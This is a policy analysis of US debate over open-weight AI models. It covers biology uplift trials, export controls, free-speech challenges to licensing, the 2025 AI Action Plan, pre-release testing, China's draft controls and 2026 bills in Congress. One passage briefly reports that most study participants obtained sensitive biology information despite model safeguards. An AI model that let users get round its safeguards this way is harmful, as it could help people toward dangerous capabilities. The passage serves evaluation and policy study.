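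The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, at 69% against 55%, but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

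With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, but it does count against the belief that mid-2025 AI could enable most beginners to make a virus.

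In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for work done on a computer. They gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 participants and did not test laboratory work. Together the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI supplied much of the knowledge a beginner lacks but little of the manual skill.

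Neither study compared open models with closed ones, though the debate over release depends on that comparison. In the laboratory trial, the AI companies' safety filters were off, so the participants had roughly what a user of an unfiltered open model has. The trial used models from 2025, and the best open models are now only months behind the closed ones, so anyone can download a much more capable model than these beginners used.

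Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This supports the case for openness, because an open model adds less danger when closed models of equal ability have weak safeguards. Advocates of restriction can reply that a company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards at any time.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, made a version of this reply in a piece published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. Righetti proposed running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This would work for closed models, where a company can respond to a bad result by tightening its safeguards, but not for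 open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. Righetti noted that the trial covered only beginners. A model might help trained scientists much more, and studying them would be harder.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argued that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open weights are safe. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any new model, however harmless. They avoided this conclusion by proposing degrees of openness that depend on a risk assessment before release. Their proposal needs quick tests that also show what people can do with a model in practice. The gap between the two 2026 studies shows how hard such tests are to design.

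### What export controls can reach

Export controls come too late for weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Tech Policy Press, the Diffusion rule did not restrict published weights because they are impossible to contain.

American export law is another obstacle because it generally does not cover software and information that anyone can freely obtain. The government can narrow this exclusion, as the Commerce Department did in 2020 for computer files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. A similar rule for the most dangerous models could stop an American company before it posts their weights, which is when the Future of Life Institute's scheme would have to work. The rule could not affect copies already on foreign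 computers.

The government can restrict a closed model much more than an open one, as it showed in June 2026. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It could not have done this if it had published the weights, because people could have kept running their own copies.

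The legal basis for the order was doubtful. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questioned whether access to a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on American servers. A foreign download of open weights plainly sends a copy abroad, but export rules exclude published material.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that Washington cannot turn off, even though the government later reversed its decision on Fable 5. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves. A Japanese company promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls".

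China is the hardest problem for any American limit on open models. An article in Just Security argued in August 2026 that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed while open releases spread new techniques around the world. Delay is a reasonable aim if the government uses the time to prepare defences. But an American licensing requirement would gain little time at present, because the best Chinese open models are ahead of the best American ones. It would matter most if an American company wanted to publish a model well beyond anything already available.

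Some defences work regardless of who built the model. Hopkins et al. and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to keep its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can catch someone trying to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Screening would make a dangerous Chinese model less useful to a terrorist without requiring anything of its developer, but it would not protect against cyberattacks.

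### Whether a licence would survive in court

A company that needed permission to publish weights could argue that the government was restricting its speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech and recommended that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

The closest precedents come from software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas and partly because licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. In 2001 another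 appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did and not what it expressed.

Weights look more like the DVD program. Nobody writes them line by line or reads them to learn an idea, and the government would restrict them because of what they enable people to do. But American courts most distrust restrictions that require people to get permission before publishing. If a court treated weights as speech, it would probably look for the safeguards that the Supreme Court demanded of film censors in 1965, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

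The Future of Life Institute's scheme would meet this standard only in part. Published red lines from NIST would limit officials' discretion and give companies something to test their models against. But the intelligence assessments would be secret, so neither the company nor the public could fully examine why officials had put a model in the RESTRICT class. The contract rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation would be easier to defend, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but it wouldn't limit what a company could publish if that company didn't want federal contracts.

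## What the Action Plan decided and what the government did next

On 23 July 2025, four months after the consultation closed, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website lists 30 headings, including "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The passage under that heading has two paragraphs of argument and five recommended actions. The quotations here come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws and policies.

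### Four reasons and a rule

The White House gave four reasons for supporting open models:

- Startups can use them without depending on one closed provider.
- Businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
- Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.
- Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value".

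Only the last reason depends on the models being American. A hospital can keep its records private just as well by running a Chinese model on its own machines. The White House also claimed less about standards than Meta, which had warned that China would set the standard for the whole world. The Plan says only that open models "could" become standards in "some areas."

The Plan does not officially define open-source AI. It describes open-source and open-weight models together as models that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify. Llama fits that description even though its training data is not public. However, the White House's argument that open models help research depends partly on access to such data.

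Under the Action Plan, whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". On a plain reading, this rejects both requiring developers to publish their models and requiring them to obtain a licence before doing so. But the Plan is a statement of policy, so it does not bind Congress or prevent a later administration from changing the policy.

Nathan Lambert co-wrote the comment that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that builds fully open models, sent to the White House. In *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published in the Interconnects newsletter the day the Plan came out, he welcomed the section and agreed with its reasons. He also thought the rule on release explained why leading Western companies published so few models, since the choice was theirs and publishing had little business value. He concluded that the country needed to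 invest in organisations without that commercial conflict. He was right about the incentives, though Ai2 is such an organisation and would gain from the investment.

### Five actions, none of which pays for a model

The Plan recommends that the government:

1. improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts;
2. work with technology companies to give researchers more private computing, models, data and software through NAIRR;
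3. build a "lean and sustainable" operation to run NAIRR;
4. publish a new national strategy for AI research and development, led by OSTP;
5. have NTIA bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of these measures funds or commissions an open model. The proposed computing market comes closest to helping someone train one. According to Lambert, a lab that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit for two or three years. In a spot market, it could buy three months of computing for immediate use, and in a forward market, it could lock in a price now for computing it will need next year. These markets would remove an obstacle for small developers, but they would still have to pay for the chips.

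NAIRR divides its resources among many researchers. Lambert considered this crucial for academic work but said it "doesn't address the problem of building great open models". For example, DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model underlying R1. A laboratory with 1,000 similar chips could do that in just under four months. If those chips were split evenly among a hundred laboratories, each would need about 30 years to train the model alone. Lambert thought OSTP understood the need to concentrate computing power, and he hoped it would follow through.

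He had not expected the NTIA meetings and thought it would be hard to make them work. If they did work, open models would gain more customers, which would give companies a better reason to publish them.

### Security tests and Chinese models

In other sections, the Plan calls for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to work "in partnership with frontier AI developers" to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The wording covers both open and closed models, but the Plan does not say what should happen if a test finds a serious danger. Under the rule on release, the developer could apparently publish the weights anyway. NTIA's 2024 report had at least recommended that the government set thresholds and prepare to act when a model crossed one.

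The Plan also gave CAISI the tasks of checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and of looking for back doors and other malicious behaviour in foreign systems used in the American economy. Neither passage mentions open weights, but in practice both apply largely to open models because China's best-known models were open. After evaluating DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported in September 2025 that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. Lambert took the Plan's emphasis on evaluation as a sign that the administration was unlikely to ban DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen soon, but he worried that testing models for their values would get caught up in arguments about "woke AI".

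Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* was more critical, arguing that Washington saw geostrategic value in advanced open models but had left the risks, and the policies needed to reduce them, "largely unaddressed". This is a fair criticism of the open-model section, which mentions no risks, but less so of the whole Plan, which would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The Plan does not, however, address models that are too dangerous to publish.

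The export-control sections focus on chips and chipmaking equipment. One broader recommendation favours joint controls with allies on "the AI tech stack". Elsewhere the Plan counts models as part of that stack, so an official could stretch the phrase to cover weights, but nothing in the text suggests that the White House meant open weights.

### What the Plan shares with the submissions

The Plan contains several things that respondents had requested, including some from groups that wanted restrictions.

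| Request | Who made it | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fund or expand NAIRR | Hugging Face, IBM, Stanford, AI Alliance | Support for NAIRR, with no sum of money and no mention of the CREATE AI Act |
| Favour open models in federal purchasing | Meta, AI Alliance | A purchasing system that lets agencies choose among models, with no preference for open ones |
| Use an agreed definition of open-source AI | Open Source Initiative | No definition |
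| Offer prizes for open models | Institute for Progress | No prizes |
| Require export licences for the most dangerous models, including open ones | Future of Life Institute | No such licence |
| Test foreign and American models | Anthropic, Institute for Progress | Evaluations by CAISI, in partnership with American developers |
| Have chips report their location | Institute for Progress, Future of Life Institute | A commitment to explore location checks |

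Officials could reuse any submission without attribution, so a match between the Plan and a submission does not prove which one, if any, influenced it. NAIRR had been running as a pilot since January 2024, so officials did not need Hugging Face's comment to learn about it. Lambert co-wrote Ai2's comment but also discussed AI privately with White House staff, so a sentence in the Plan that resembles the comment might have come from one of those conversations instead. Showing influence would require drafts, internal messages or an account from someone who wrote the Plan.

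The Action Plan left out both the licence the Future of Life Institute had asked for and the prizes the Institute for Progress had asked for.

### What the government delivered

In August 2025, three weeks after the Plan, the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with about half the money coming from the foundation. This went further than the Plan, whose five actions included no direct support of this kind. The Plan probably did not cause the award, since one of that size takes longer than three weeks to arrange.

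In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run NAIRR after the pilot. This is a step towards a permanent operation, but it does not guarantee lasting funding. It is harder to judge whether the Plan brought in more private computing, because Nvidia, Microsoft and others were already contributing to the pilot. It is unclear how far the government has got with the computing market and the NTIA meetings.

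The research strategy is late. OSTP asked the public for ideas in April 2025, before the Action Plan appeared, and called the document a 2025 plan. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August 2026 that an AI plan from OSTP was still due, apparently this one. The article also examined a new White House strategy on technology for national security, which names 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy, but does not mention open weights or open-source software development in its 24 pages. This second strategy is mostly about military technology and describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission does not amount to a change of policy. But it does suggest that the "geostrategic value" of open models had not become a priority throughout the government.

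In September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced an agreement that made it easier for federal agencies to use Meta's open Llama models. Llama was already free, but GSA verified that the models met federal requirements, so departments did not have to negotiate separately. GSA presented the agreement as support for the Action Plan and emphasised that agencies could keep control of their data.

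The agreement probably saved officials some work, but it did not favor open models over closed ones. The agency had announced deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the previous month, at a dollar or less per agency. Throughout the Llama announcement, it called the model "open source", as Meta does.

### Testing before release

By the summer of 2026 the administration had grown more worried about what AI could do, especially in hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on the subject. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before wider release, and the National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do.

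The president had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May. PBS reported that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the 30 days replaced a planned 90-day review, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The word "publication" means officials cannot use this order to require a permit for posting open weights. They may still have other powers, such as export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's closed models that same month. Mondaq's analysis added that companies might find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite scrutiny.

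The order did not define "covered frontier models", as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* pointed out, so it was unclear whether the review would include open-weight models. The order gave agencies 60 days to carry out its instructions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

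On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted more computing power for startups and researchers, and shared datasets and evaluation tools. The signatories included Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed.

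The signatories admitted more than most of the 2025 submissions had, accepting that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. It helps less with biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, but the signatories do not say what evidence would justify them.

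Anthropic was not among the signatories. Its own statement on open weights said that whether a model had open weights was "irrelevant" to the danger of authoritarian governments using powerful AI for military superiority or repression. The worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. That is true, so limiting American open releases would do little about this danger.

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for the voluntary reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. They cited three anonymous sources, and the White House had not published the text. They did not say the exemption was limited to American models, though a voluntary review could hardly have covered Chinese ones anyway.

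The exemption is odd from a safety standpoint, because developers can fix a flaw in every copy of an open model only if testing finds it before release.

A defender of the exemption can answer that open models trail closed ones by several months, so if officials have already tested a closed model with the same abilities, they know roughly what to expect from the open one. This argument relies on the lead time for policymaking that NTIA described, and it works only while the gap lasts. It would fail if a company released an open model at the frontier, and the exemption as reported made no exception for such a release.

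### Second thoughts in Beijing

While Washington was exempting open models, China began to reconsider them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cited a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on its AI models. The Chinese commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring public release of their most advanced models, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security. Beijing announced draft controls in October.

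Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a three-level system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. This resembles the division the Institute for Progress had proposed to Washington. It also weakens an argument that American opponents of restriction have used since R1, that China will give away whatever the United States holds back. But the controls were still drafts.

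### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the reviews had become less voluntary than the June order implied. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

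None of the three appears to be aimed at open weights. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The announcement promised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but it did not mention open models, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

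General rules could still affect open developers more than closed ones. Approval before release would matter most for open weights, since an emergency order issued afterwards could not recall the copies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Suppose a firm downloads an open model and uses it as an agent, and the agent breaks into another company's computers. The publisher of the weights could not have watched for this and cut off access, as a closed developer could have. Unless the final text limited this liability, the publisher's lawyers might advise against releasing the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) had warned in August that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries.

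Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
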